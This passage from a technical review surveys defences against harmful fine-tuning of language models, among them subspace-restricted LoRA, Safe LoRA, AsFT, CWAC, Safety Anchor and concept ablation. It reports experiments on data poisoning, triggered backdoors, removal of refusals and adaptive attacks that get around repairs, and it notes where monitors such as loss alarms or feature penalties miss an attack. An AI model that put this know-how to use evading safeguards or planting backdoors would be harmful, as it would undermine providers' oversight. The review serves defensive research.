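This is much tighter than a write-side restriction, which can leave 69,632 trainable numbers in a single matrix. Each of Polly's directions changes the whole adapter, so training can't adjust what the adapter reads separately from what it writes. At 16 bits each, the 128 numbers take up 256 bytes.

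On clean classification data, the restricted method matched ordinary LoRA trained on the same data for the same number of steps. Polly then inverted labels in the training data, which for film reviews would mean labeling positive reviews as negative. After ordinary LoRA, 3–26% of the model's answers were correct. On a two-label task, guessing would score about 50%, so a score this low would mean the model had learned the inverted labels. The restricted method kept accuracy at 62–96% on the tasks that the pool covered.

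Ordinary LoRA did better on clean data for tasks that the pool covered poorly, so it matters how many tasks a pool covers. *LoRASpace* (2026) provides some evidence about coverage. Twelve Flan-T5 adapters from different creators, for jobs such as car-rental dialogue and meeting summaries, needed 155 dimensions on their own but added only 35 to a pool built from 48 other tasks. Coverage was much worse for an image generator, where a pool captured 15–64% of the squared size of adapters from outside it.

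A broad pool of adapters is good for customers, but it also gives an attacker more existing behaviours to exploit. Polly tested this with backdoors, using an attacker who knew about the subspace and optimised within it. On one task, the backdoor's target behaviour was unlike anything in the pool, and the attack succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 100% under ordinary LoRA. On the other, many adapters in the pool already showed the target behaviour, and the attack succeeded 85% of the time. Polly notes that two tasks can suggest this pattern but can't establish it.

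The method also assumes that the pool is trustworthy. A provider who built the pool from public adapters would first have to check the work of many strangers.

### Training loss as an alarm

The restricted method can't fit corrupted data, so its training loss stays high, and the provider can use this as a warning sign with no extra work. In Polly's tests, the loss on corrupted data was about 120 times the loss on clean data, so a provider could stop any run whose loss doesn't fall.

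This should work best when much of the dataset is bad. Suppose clean examples have an average loss of 1 and corrupted ones 120, and that these figures stay the same when the two are mixed. If 5% of the examples are corrupted, the average is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 120 = 6.95,

which is easy to notice. If 0.1% are corrupted, the average is only about 1.12. Checking the loss on each example separately would help, though the provider would then have to decide what to do about honest examples that are unusually hard.

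High loss can also mean that the customer has a legitimate task that the pool doesn't cover. If an attack succeeds inside the subspace, as it mostly did on Polly's second backdoor task, the model can fit the attack's examples, so the alarm probably won't go off.

### Would this protect a chat model's refusals?

Polly's experiments test whether poisoned data can make a model give wrong answers on familiar tasks, not whether the model can learn a dangerous skill. Polly's permitted directions also come from whole adapters instead of recognisable features.

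Label inversion may also be unusually easy to block, because it requires the opposite of what the relevant adapters in the pool do. An attack on a chat model's refusals only requires the model to answer the question, which an instruction-following adapter already does. If the pattern in Polly's two backdoor tasks holds generally, removing refusals would more closely resemble the attack that succeeded 85% of the time. Nobody seems to have tested this with a pool of adapters, but several groups have tried to protect refusals with other subspaces.

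### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, let fine-tuning run without restriction and corrected the update afterwards. For each adapted matrix, they subtracted the weights of the base model from those of the safety-trained chat model:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.

They then projected the update onto the span of V's columns, using

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

and replaced ΔW with ĈΔW. The idea is that V contains whatever safety training changed, so an update inside its span should be compatible with safety.

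This formula works only if V's columns are linearly independent, because otherwise the inverse doesn't exist. Hsu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices, which are square in Llama-2-7B-Chat, so independent columns would span the whole space. Ĉ would then be the identity and would remove nothing, just like a permitted list containing the whole dictionary. They still measured good safety scores with Ĉ, so some other part of the calculation, perhaps rounding error in the inverse, must have been responsible.

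They also offer a faster version that gave better results:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖.

C multiplies the part of the update along V's i-th output direction by σᵢ²/‖V‖, where σᵢ is V's strength in that direction, so it isn't a true projection. This scaling gives the most weight to the directions that safety training changed most, but it can also shrink the whole update, and either effect could restore refusals.

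Safe LoRA also leaves the updates to most layers uncorrected. It measures the similarity between ΔW and CΔW in each layer and replaces the update only where the similarity is below a threshold. Hsu and colleagues found that correcting about 11% of layers was enough for Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed up to 35%. In the other layers, any changes from training on the harmful data remain.

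After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on 100 harmful examples and the faster version was applied, GPT-4 rated the model's answers to harmful requests 1.055 on average, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. This was about as safe as the original model.

### AsFT

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, moved the restriction into training. They added a soft penalty to the training loss,

λ‖(I − Ĉ)ΔW‖²,

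which has the same form as Kowsar and colleagues' confine term but uses the difference between chat and base weights instead of SAE features. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to sort news stories by topic, with 1,000 examples of which up to a fifth were harmful. The share of unsafe replies to new harmful requests was:

| Harmful share of training data | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
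| 0% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 15% | 24.4% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 6.0% |

AsFT averaged 83.8% accuracy on the news task, compared with 83.3% for ordinary LoRA and 81.0% for Safe LoRA.

Other settings were harder. When the legitimate task was school maths and 10% of the data was harmful, 56.0% of replies were unsafe after ordinary LoRA, 36.0% after Safe LoRA and 14.4% after AsFT. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on the news task, the figures were 73.6%, 26.4% and 15.2%. AsFT prevented most of the unsafe replies seen with ordinary LoRA, but about one reply in seven was still unsafe.

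It's less clear that AsFT works for the reason Yang and colleagues give. They describe a "narrow safety basin", in which a model stays safe if its weights move along the alignment direction V but quickly becomes unsafe if they move at right angles to it. As evidence, they report that updates from harmful training have a cosine similarity of about 0.0006 with V. But random directions are also nearly at right angles to V, with a similarity of about 0.008, and Yang and colleagues build on earlier work in which moderate moves in random directions left models safe. Being at right angles to V therefore can't be what makes an update harmful. Yang and colleagues also don't give the similarity for updates from harmless data, which would show whether V distinguishes harmful updates from harmless ones.

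AsFT's penalty can be read in two ways. If V is a matrix, AsFT has the same problem as the exact version of Safe LoRA, and the penalty is always zero when V is square with independent columns. If V is one long vector, the penalty covers every direction except one, so it nearly amounts to penalizing the total size of the update. The experiments may have used an approximation that avoids both problems, but penalizing size alone could plausibly have produced some of the benefit.

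Yang and colleagues tried penalising movement along V instead, and the harmful scores stayed high. But if V is a single direction, that penalty restricts almost nothing. In that case, the experiment compares a tight restriction with a very loose one, so it can't show that V is a better choice than some other direction.

### Why the comparison needs a random subspace

Any sufficiently tight restriction can make a model look safer. Suppose harmful training pushes a model 1.5 units away from refusing, and it stops refusing once the push exceeds 1 unit. Now project the update onto a random subspace that contains a quarter of the dimensions. On average, only a quarter of the original push survives:

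1.5 × 1/4 = 0.375.

The model refuses again, even though the subspace is unrelated to safety. The same projection would leave only a quarter of any useful change the update made.

A restriction applied during training can have a similar effect by slowing learning. If researchers stop the restricted and unrestricted runs after the same number of steps, the restricted model may have learned less of everything. To show that the chosen directions matter, a defence has to outperform an equally restrictive one that uses random directions.

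*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples, then applied a projection modelled on Safe LoRA to every adapted matrix. It compared this projection with one onto a random subspace of the same dimension, and with a control that shrank each matrix's update by the same amount but kept its direction. Two of the attacks were ordinary fine-tuning runs. Two more, labelled A and B here, came from attackers who had adapted their training to get around a different repair.

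The outcome was the share of 50 harmful prompts that the repaired model refused in fluent language. The original model refused 92–96%.

| Repair after training | Size of update left | Ordinary attack on all matrices | Ordinary attack on attention only | Adaptive attack A | Adaptive attack B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2–6% |
| Alignment projection | 8–17% | 88–96% | 80–94% | 94–98% | 92–94% |
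| Equal shrinkage, same direction | 8–17% | 48–78% | 28–70% | 94–98% | 92–94% |
| Random subspace | 42–46% | 2–36% | 2–22% | 44–78% | 94–96% |

For attack B, the random subspace did as well as the alignment subspace (94–96% compared with 92–94%). This is too little evidence to conclude that the alignment directions are worthless, because the figures come from only two training runs, and with 50 prompts, one answer changes the result by two percentage points.

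The tie probably occurred because attack B made a small update. The updates in both adaptive attacks were a little over a third as large as in the ordinary attack on all matrices. Simply shrinking them worked as well as the alignment projection, so these two attacks provide no evidence that the projection's directions matter.

In the ordinary attacks, the alignment projection restored far more refusals than the random subspace, but this comparison is unfair because the random subspace left a much larger update in place. Shrinking the update by an equal amount is a better control. The alignment projection beat that too, by 88–96% to 48–78% in one case and by 80–94% to 28–70% in the other. So shrinkage seems to explain much of the recovery, and the choice of directions some of the rest.

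These gains also depended on correcting every matrix. When the researchers corrected only those with a similarity below 0.5, the model refused at most 4% of prompts after either ordinary attack. This is a reason for concern about Safe LoRA's practice of leaving most layers uncorrected, although the researchers scaled VVᵀ differently, so the thresholds aren't directly comparable.

The attacks contained no legitimate task, so we can't tell how much useful learning the projection would have deleted. It might have been a lot, since the projection left only 8–17% of the update's size. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' safest SafeLoRA model lost 18 points of maths accuracy.

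### Freezing most of the model

*Refusal Localizes* also tests a restriction during training, by freezing the first 18 of the model's 32 layers. It freezes these layers because, after an unrestricted attack, replacing the activations around layer 18 with the original model's had restored refusals, which suggested that the damage was in the earlier layers.

With 100 training examples, of which 5 were harmful, the partly frozen model still refused 74–92% of harmful prompts and learned its legitimate task. Without freezing, it refused 0–10%. Freezing the last 18 layers instead gave 2–6%, so the location of the frozen layers mattered. With 15 harmful examples, the partly frozen model refused only 8–14%. The protection may be enough for a customer whose data contain a few harmful examples by accident, but an attacker would include more.

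Freezing more layers often failed too. In runs with 100 harmful examples, training only the last layer reduced Llama's refusal rate to 0–3%. As more layers were frozen, training made larger changes to each matrix left unfrozen. OLMo-2-13B was an exception and still refused 90–96% of prompts when only its last layer was trained.

In some other models, refusal rates understate how well freezing layers prevented unsafe answers. With one trainable layer, Qwen2.5-14B refused only 7–10% of prompts, but an automated judge rated 0–3% of its answers unsafe. Across the six models with their lower layers frozen, 30% of replies were safe but contained no standard refusal phrase, compared with 7% after unrestricted attacks. One such reply repeated a request for a data-stealing program and then called it illegal and unethical.

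The choice of what to freeze can matter more than the amount. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on a legitimate task, then scored its unsafe behaviour under four kinds of harmful request, where lower scores are safer. The score was 53.8 after ordinary fine-tuning and 18.4 when they froze the half of the weights most relevant to safety. When they expressed the weights in coordinates based on the model's activations, freezing only 10% of them lowered the score to 14.7. This is good evidence that freezing directions chosen from activations can preserve safe behaviour with few frozen weights, at least when the training data are harmless.

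### Restricting the result instead of the direction

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, also use projection to defend against harmful data, but they don't limit training to a fixed set of directions. They allow any update that keeps the model's loss on a set of safe examples, L_safe, below a limit τ. After each ordinary training step, they check this loss. If it is too high, they move the weights by

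−((L_safe − τ) / ‖g‖²) g,

where g is the gradient of the safe loss. For example, if the loss is 0.2 above the limit and ‖g‖² is 4, they move by −0.05g, which lowers the loss by about 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. They also cap the size of this correction, so a single step may not bring the loss all the way back.

This directly limits the model's behaviour, but only on the kinds of request that the safe examples cover. Chen and colleagues mixed maths problems with 10% harmful data and varied how closely the safe examples resembled the training data. Attacks succeeded 68.8% of the time when the resemblance was low and 11.4% of the time when it was fairly high. The rate rose to 16.6% when the safe examples were so similar to the training data that they covered only a narrow range of harms.

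A provider could combine this method with a write-side restriction by correcting only the coefficients of the permitted features. If the permitted features can remove refusals, as Galichin and colleagues' results suggest, the check on safe examples might detect that loss. But those examples mostly teach a model when to refuse, so they might not stop it from learning a dangerous fact that it refuses to repeat but that a later jailbreak could extract.

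### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a model on harmful data while restricting its updates to a small set of SAE features, then tested whether it gained a capability it had lacked. Each of the closest studies lacks part of this design. Kowsar and colleagues used harmless data, Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked a few SAE features instead of permitting only a few, Polly tested familiar tasks, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't restrict the update.

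The experiment would start from a filtered model and its unfiltered twin. Researchers would choose the support from clean examples of an ordinary customer task, then mix text about the missing subject into that task's training data and compare at least four versions of fine-tuning:

- ordinary LoRA;
- LoRA with its write side confined to the chosen SAE features;
- LoRA confined to a random subspace of the same dimension;
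- ordinary LoRA with its update shrunk to the size of the SAE-restricted one.

They should compare these versions at equal accuracy on the customer's task, because after equal numbers of training steps, a version that learns slowly could look safe. They should also try several support sizes, such as 64, 256 and 1,024 features, and raise the share of harmful text until the restriction fails. Some of the attacks should come from people who know which features are permitted.

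The most encouraging result would be that a model restricted to the SAE support learned the customer's task but not the missing subject, while a model restricted to the random subspace learned both or neither. That would mean the choice of features had separated useful learning from harmful learning. If the two restrictions worked equally well, the benefit would come from limiting the number of directions, and the provider wouldn't need the SAE dictionary. If the model learned the missing subject within the SAE support about as easily as with ordinary LoRA, its existing features would have been enough for the new capability.

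The test needs far more than 50 questions. If a model answers 35% of multiple-choice questions correctly, the standard error is about 6.7 percentage points with 50 questions and 1.5 with 1,000. A small test could therefore miss a substantial gain in dangerous knowledge.

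## Does restricting activations as well as weights close the gap?

A provider that runs the training can restrict activations as well as weights, by monitoring the activations during training and penalising or removing changes it doesn't want. Researchers have tried this in several ways, mostly to preserve refusals or to stop bad behaviour from spreading beyond the training task.

### Restricting both at once

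*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a provider has to restrict both weights and activations. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights by ΔW and its input activation by Δh, restricting ΔW doesn't stop the old weights from turning the changed input into a changed output. Restricting activations can limit Δh, but only on the prompts where the provider checks them. On a new prompt with activation h′, the updated weights still add ΔW h′ to the layer's output, and this term could be large.

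However, a prompt's activations can change only if some weight has changed, so a provider that froze every weight would also keep Δh at zero. The gap comes from the matrices and directions that a weight restriction leaves unrestricted.

Peng and colleagues propose Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC), which has one part for weights and one for activations. For the weights, they run the safety-trained model on harmful prompts that it refuses, and record the inputs to the last feed-forward matrix of a layer as the columns of X. They want an update with ΔW X = 0, so that the matrix's outputs for those inputs stay the same. To get one, they use a read-side restriction, which lets the update respond only to input directions in which X has almost no component.

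For the activations, they train an SAE mostly on harmful prompts that the model refuses and pick the 100 features most closely tied to safety. During fine-tuning, they run a batch of harmful prompts alongside each batch of training data and penalize the squared change in those features. The penalty works like the anchor term in CGR, except that it measures drift on harmful prompts instead of on the customer's data.

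In practice, CWAC bounds neither ΔW nor Δh. The weight rule limits which inputs an update responds to but not how large the update is, and it doesn't constrain the attention matrices. The penalty applies to 100 features and leaves the rest of the activation unconstrained. Peng and colleagues project the gradients and then train with a version of Adam, which can move an update back out of the permitted space, so even ΔW X = 0 holds only approximately.

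### How well did CWAC preserve refusals?

Peng and colleagues trained four chat models on 5,000 harmless examples of sorting film reviews, sorting news stories or solving maths problems, then used a classifier to judge the models' answers to harmful prompts. On average across the three tasks, 42–66% of answers were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the model. With CWAC, 10–11% were unsafe for three of the models and 24% for Mistral-7B, and accuracy on the tasks was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

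They also mixed harmful examples into the film reviews and trained Llama-2-7B on the result:

| Harmful share of training data | Unsafe answers, ordinary fine-tuning | AsFT | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72.7% | 38.5% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 78.9% | 39.9% | 20.0% |
| 20% | 74.9% | 43.6% | 22.6% |
| 50% | 82.0% | 45.8% | 30.8% |

CWAC greatly reduced the share of unsafe answers at every level of harmful data, but that share still tripled as the amount of harmful data increased. The rise was smaller for Llama-3-8B trained on maths problems, from 7.8% with 5% harmful data to 10.0% with 20%. In a separate test, raising the learning rate increased the share of unsafe answers with CWAC from 35% to 68%.

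The ablation should show whether either restriction works without the other. It used the same three tasks. The averages below are calculated from the individual task scores, because two of the averages that Peng and colleagues print don't match those scores.

| Unsafe answers | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
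| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

The weight restriction alone produced most of the safety gain. Adding the activation penalty improved safety on average for three models, but the weight restriction alone gave safer results in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and task, including all three for Mistral. Some of these differences may be noise, since CWAC left 9.9% of Llama-2's answers unsafe after film-review training in the main comparison but 15.8% in the ablation.

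*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* also counts against the claim that restricting weights isn't enough. Its method restricts only weights, again by stopping updates from responding to harmful prompts. It kept harmfulness low with up to 20% unsafe training data, so a well-chosen read-side rule seems to preserve refusals fairly well on its own. Neither study tested a write-side rule. The case for also restricting activations is stronger there, because the update can respond to any input.

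### Holding the final step fixed

Fine-tuning can still change the layers after a restricted activation. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue that large models have so many redundant internal pathways that training can usually get around a restriction on some of them. They therefore restrict the last activation, just before the model chooses a token.

At that point the computation is simple. The model gives each possible token t the score

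score(t) = h · w_t,

where h is the final activation and w_t is a fixed vector for that token. If fine-tuning moves h by at most ε, the gap between the scores of two tokens a and b can change by at most ε‖w_a − w_b‖. Suppose the original model prefers a token that starts a refusal over one that starts a harmful answer by 5 points, and the two token vectors are 2 units apart. Training would then have to move h by at least 2.5 units to reverse that preference.

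Lu and colleagues take a few harmful questions, which they call safety anchors, and store the original model's final activation at the end of each one. During fine-tuning, they add a penalty of 50 times the average squared distance from the stored activations. The provider doesn't need an SAE or a list of features.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks, with 10% harmful data and 20 passes through each dataset. After ordinary fine-tuning, an average of 70.7% of answers to new harmful questions were unsafe. With eight anchors, the figure was 5.7%, and the average task score was almost unchanged (78.2 compared with 78.1). On film reviews, 7.3% of answers were unsafe with anchors when 30% of the data was harmful. At the usual 10%, a single anchor reduced the rate to about 6%. In a backdoor test, where the harmful training questions ended in a trigger word, 65.7% of answers to triggered questions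 were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 4.7% with the anchors.

The effect of the restriction depended heavily on where it was applied. When Lu and colleagues applied the same penalty at different layers of a 32-layer model, 76.8% of answers were unsafe with the penalty at layer 2, 55.9% at layer 30, and 5.8% at the last layer.

In contrast, Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that blocking SAE features at the last layer reduced emergent misalignment much less than blocking them at layer 20. Their last-layer SAE came from the base model instead of the chat model, which may explain part of the difference. Lu and colleagues also use a different kind of penalty, which holds the whole activation in place on harmful questions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu hold back only a small set of features on the training answers and leave every other direction free, so the model still has many other ways to raise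 the score of a bad token at the last layer.

The guarantee from anchoring covers only the anchor questions, and only the activation at the end of each question, which determines the first token of the reply. Protection for other questions depends on the model treating them similarly. Lu and colleagues give some evidence that it does. The final activations for new harmful questions lay close to an anchor's, with an average squared distance of about 2.5, compared with 6.8 for harmless inputs. But the harmless inputs were sentences from film reviews, which are easy to tell apart from questions about bombs. A fairer comparison would use harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as how to store pesticides. If their activations also lie close to an anchor's, a customer may find it hard to change how the model answers them.

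Lu and colleagues also say that the method doesn't directly address jailbreaks, which get around a refusal without further training. If a jailbreak gets the model past the first few words, the anchor may do little to limit what follows.

### Removing concepts during training

A provider could instead prevent training from using particular concepts. In concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, researchers delete unwanted directions from the activations while the model trains:

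h ← (I − P)h,

where P is the projection onto the span of those directions. Later layers then receive no information along them. A weight change that only strengthens an unwanted direction at that point can't lower the training loss, so training has no reason to make it. After training, the researchers take the projection away and the model runs normally.

To find the directions, the researchers can fine-tune the model once without any restriction and compare its activations with the original model's. They use either the principal components of the difference or SAE features, then read examples of text that strongly activate each direction. In models trained to write insecure code, text about crime, violence or secrets activated some of the directions. The researchers chose directions like these and repeated the training from the start with them removed.

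Using principal components, CAFT reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and 6 in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. Both models could still write insecure code, which the training data taught. Models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned when their code was equally insecure, so CAFT did more than slow down learning. Removing the directions people had picked by reading also worked better than removing random or top-ranked ones.

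SAE features helped too, but less than principal components. They did better in another set of tests, where every training example contained a misleading clue. In one of these, a model had to choose a pronoun based on grammar, but the right answer in training always matched a gender stereotype about the person's job. On some tasks, CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% on examples where the clue was reversed. It failed on a task that required separating two related grammatical concepts, because the researchers couldn't find features that isolated one from the other.

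The researchers warn that the removed subspace may be "leaky", meaning that the model represents the same concept in another way, which could happen through feature splitting, for example. Even if the removal is perfect, the model may learn some other unwanted behaviour that nobody thought to remove. The method guarantees only that the chosen directions are absent at the chosen layers during training, which makes better behaviour afterwards more likely but not certain.

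Removing too much can also stop the model from learning its task, as happened when Nadaf removed persona directions.

### Charging for features that were off

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* instead uses a permitted list that changes from one image to the next. Its method, SAE-FT, uses an SAE that describes each image with exactly 16 of 2,048 features. Training should keep those 16 and mainly change how strong they are.

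The method adds two penalties. Let r be the image encoder's final activation, s the feature strengths and D the SAE's decoder. The first penalty is

‖(r_new − r_old) − D(s_new − s_old)‖².

The paper describes this as keeping changes inside the span of the dictionary. That can't be quite right, since 2,048 features will normally span the whole 512-dimensional space. But we can rearrange the expression inside the bars as

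(r_new − D s_new) − (r_old − D s_old),

which is the change in the SAE's reconstruction error. So the penalty discourages training from hiding changes in the part of the activation that the SAE can't describe. This is one of the gaps that a write-side restriction leaves open.

The second penalty applies to any feature that is on for an image after fine-tuning but was off for the same image in the original model. Because the SAE always has 16 active features, a new feature has to displace an old one, so the penalty discourages turning old features off as well as turning new ones on. Unlike a write-side restriction, it also penalizes an old feature for responding to new inputs. If the same idea worked in a language model, it would make a backdoor harder to learn, since the trigger would have to turn on features that were off before.

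These are still soft penalties, and they apply only to the final activation on the training images. The original and fine-tuned models shared 19% of their active features after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and 78% after SAE-FT. A plain penalty on the size of the change in r, which doesn't use an SAE, already gave 67%.

The plain penalty was also almost as accurate as SAE-FT. It scored 82.8% on ImageNet, compared with 82.9% for SAE-FT, and averaged 64.5% on four harder versions of the test, where SAE-FT averaged 64.6%. The paper describes SAE-FT's gain as marginal and presents finer control over features as the main benefit. That control depends on the SAE. When the researchers doubled the number of active features to 32 without adjusting the penalties, accuracy on one of the harder tests fell from 52.6% to 46.3%.

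### Is it better to permit features or forbid them?

SAE-FT and the write-side restriction permit only a chosen set of features, while CAFT and the method of Ustaomeroglu and Qu block a chosen set and allow the rest. Blocking a few features leaves training far more room than permitting a few. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, blocking 20 independent directions leaves 4,076 open, and a random direction loses only about 0.5% of its squared length. If only 256 directions are permitted, it loses about 94%.

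Forbidding a short list of features therefore interferes very little with the customer's fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked the 20 features from their financial-advice experiment while training on six kinds of data, including bad legal and career advice. On average, this cut emergent misalignment by 93%, while the models' success at their narrow tasks fell by only about 4%. Blocking 20 random features didn't help.

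But the short list also leaves many features that can substitute for the forbidden ones, as FSRL showed too. After two passes through the financial data with a weaker penalty, misalignment returned to about 32%, although the penalty's value stayed near zero throughout. The forbidden features hadn't come back, so a provider that monitored only those features would have seen nothing wrong. Adding the substitutes to the list helped, but longer lists tended to make the intended task harder to learn.

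Forbidding features probably works best when the bad behaviour is a side effect of training. The data in these experiments rewarded insecure code or bad advice but didn't directly reward, for example, hostility towards humans. Once a restriction blocks the easiest route to misalignment, little in the data pushes the model towards another. In harmful fine-tuning, every harmful example directly rewards the model for complying, so training would keep pushing it to comply using features that aren't forbidden. Neither CAFT nor the feature-blocking experiments tested whether forbidding features works in that case.

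A forbidden list also requires the provider to know what to forbid. With CAFT, a provider could partly solve this by running a trial fine-tune on the customer's data, seeing which directions changed, and removing the worrying ones in the real run. Principal components can pick up a direction that the SAE's dictionary lacks, but someone has to interpret them, and if only 0.1% of the data is poisoned, the effect of that data might not show up among the main components.

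A permitted list takes less foresight, but the provider may leave out something the customer needs. Anchoring the final activation on harmful questions looks like a sensible addition to a write-side list. The list would limit what the update can write, and the anchor would check whether the model still starts its replies with a refusal. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

### Did any of these methods block a new capability?

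None of the four studies tested whether a restriction stops a model from learning a dangerous skill it lacked. The tests of CWAC and Safety Anchor count unsafe answers, so they show only that restricting activations can make existing harmful capabilities harder to elicit.

Safety Anchor could even hide that a model has learned a harmful capability. If a customer's data included technical documents about a dangerous subject, the model could learn the facts but still begin its reply to a direct question with a refusal, so the harmfulness score would stay low. Researchers could check for this by training a filtered model with the anchors in place, then giving it multiple-choice questions that it has no reason to refuse.

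CAFT is designed to let a model learn the task in the data without the side effects. If the task itself is harmful, the model will still learn it, unless the removed directions happen to be ones the task needs. Models trained with CAFT still learned to write insecure code, but they could probably do so already, so this doesn't clearly show that they acquired a new capability.

The closest thing to a test of whether a model can still learn a new skill comes from using SAE-FT to train CLIP to identify wild animals in photographs from automatic cameras. The original model scored 8.7 out of 100. It scored 49.6 after SAE-FT and 47.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. SAE-FT's penalty on new features didn't prevent a large improvement, which makes it seem less likely that such a penalty would block a harmful skill.

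However, the original model may have had more of the skill than its score suggests. It had to match each photograph to an animal's name, whereas fine-tuning also trained a new classifier on top of the image encoder. CLIP's features might already have distinguished the species without being linked to the right names. Training only the classifier, with the encoder frozen, would show how much of the gain came from the classifier. The 78% overlap in features comes from ImageNet, so we also don't know how many features changed when the model learned to recognise the animals.
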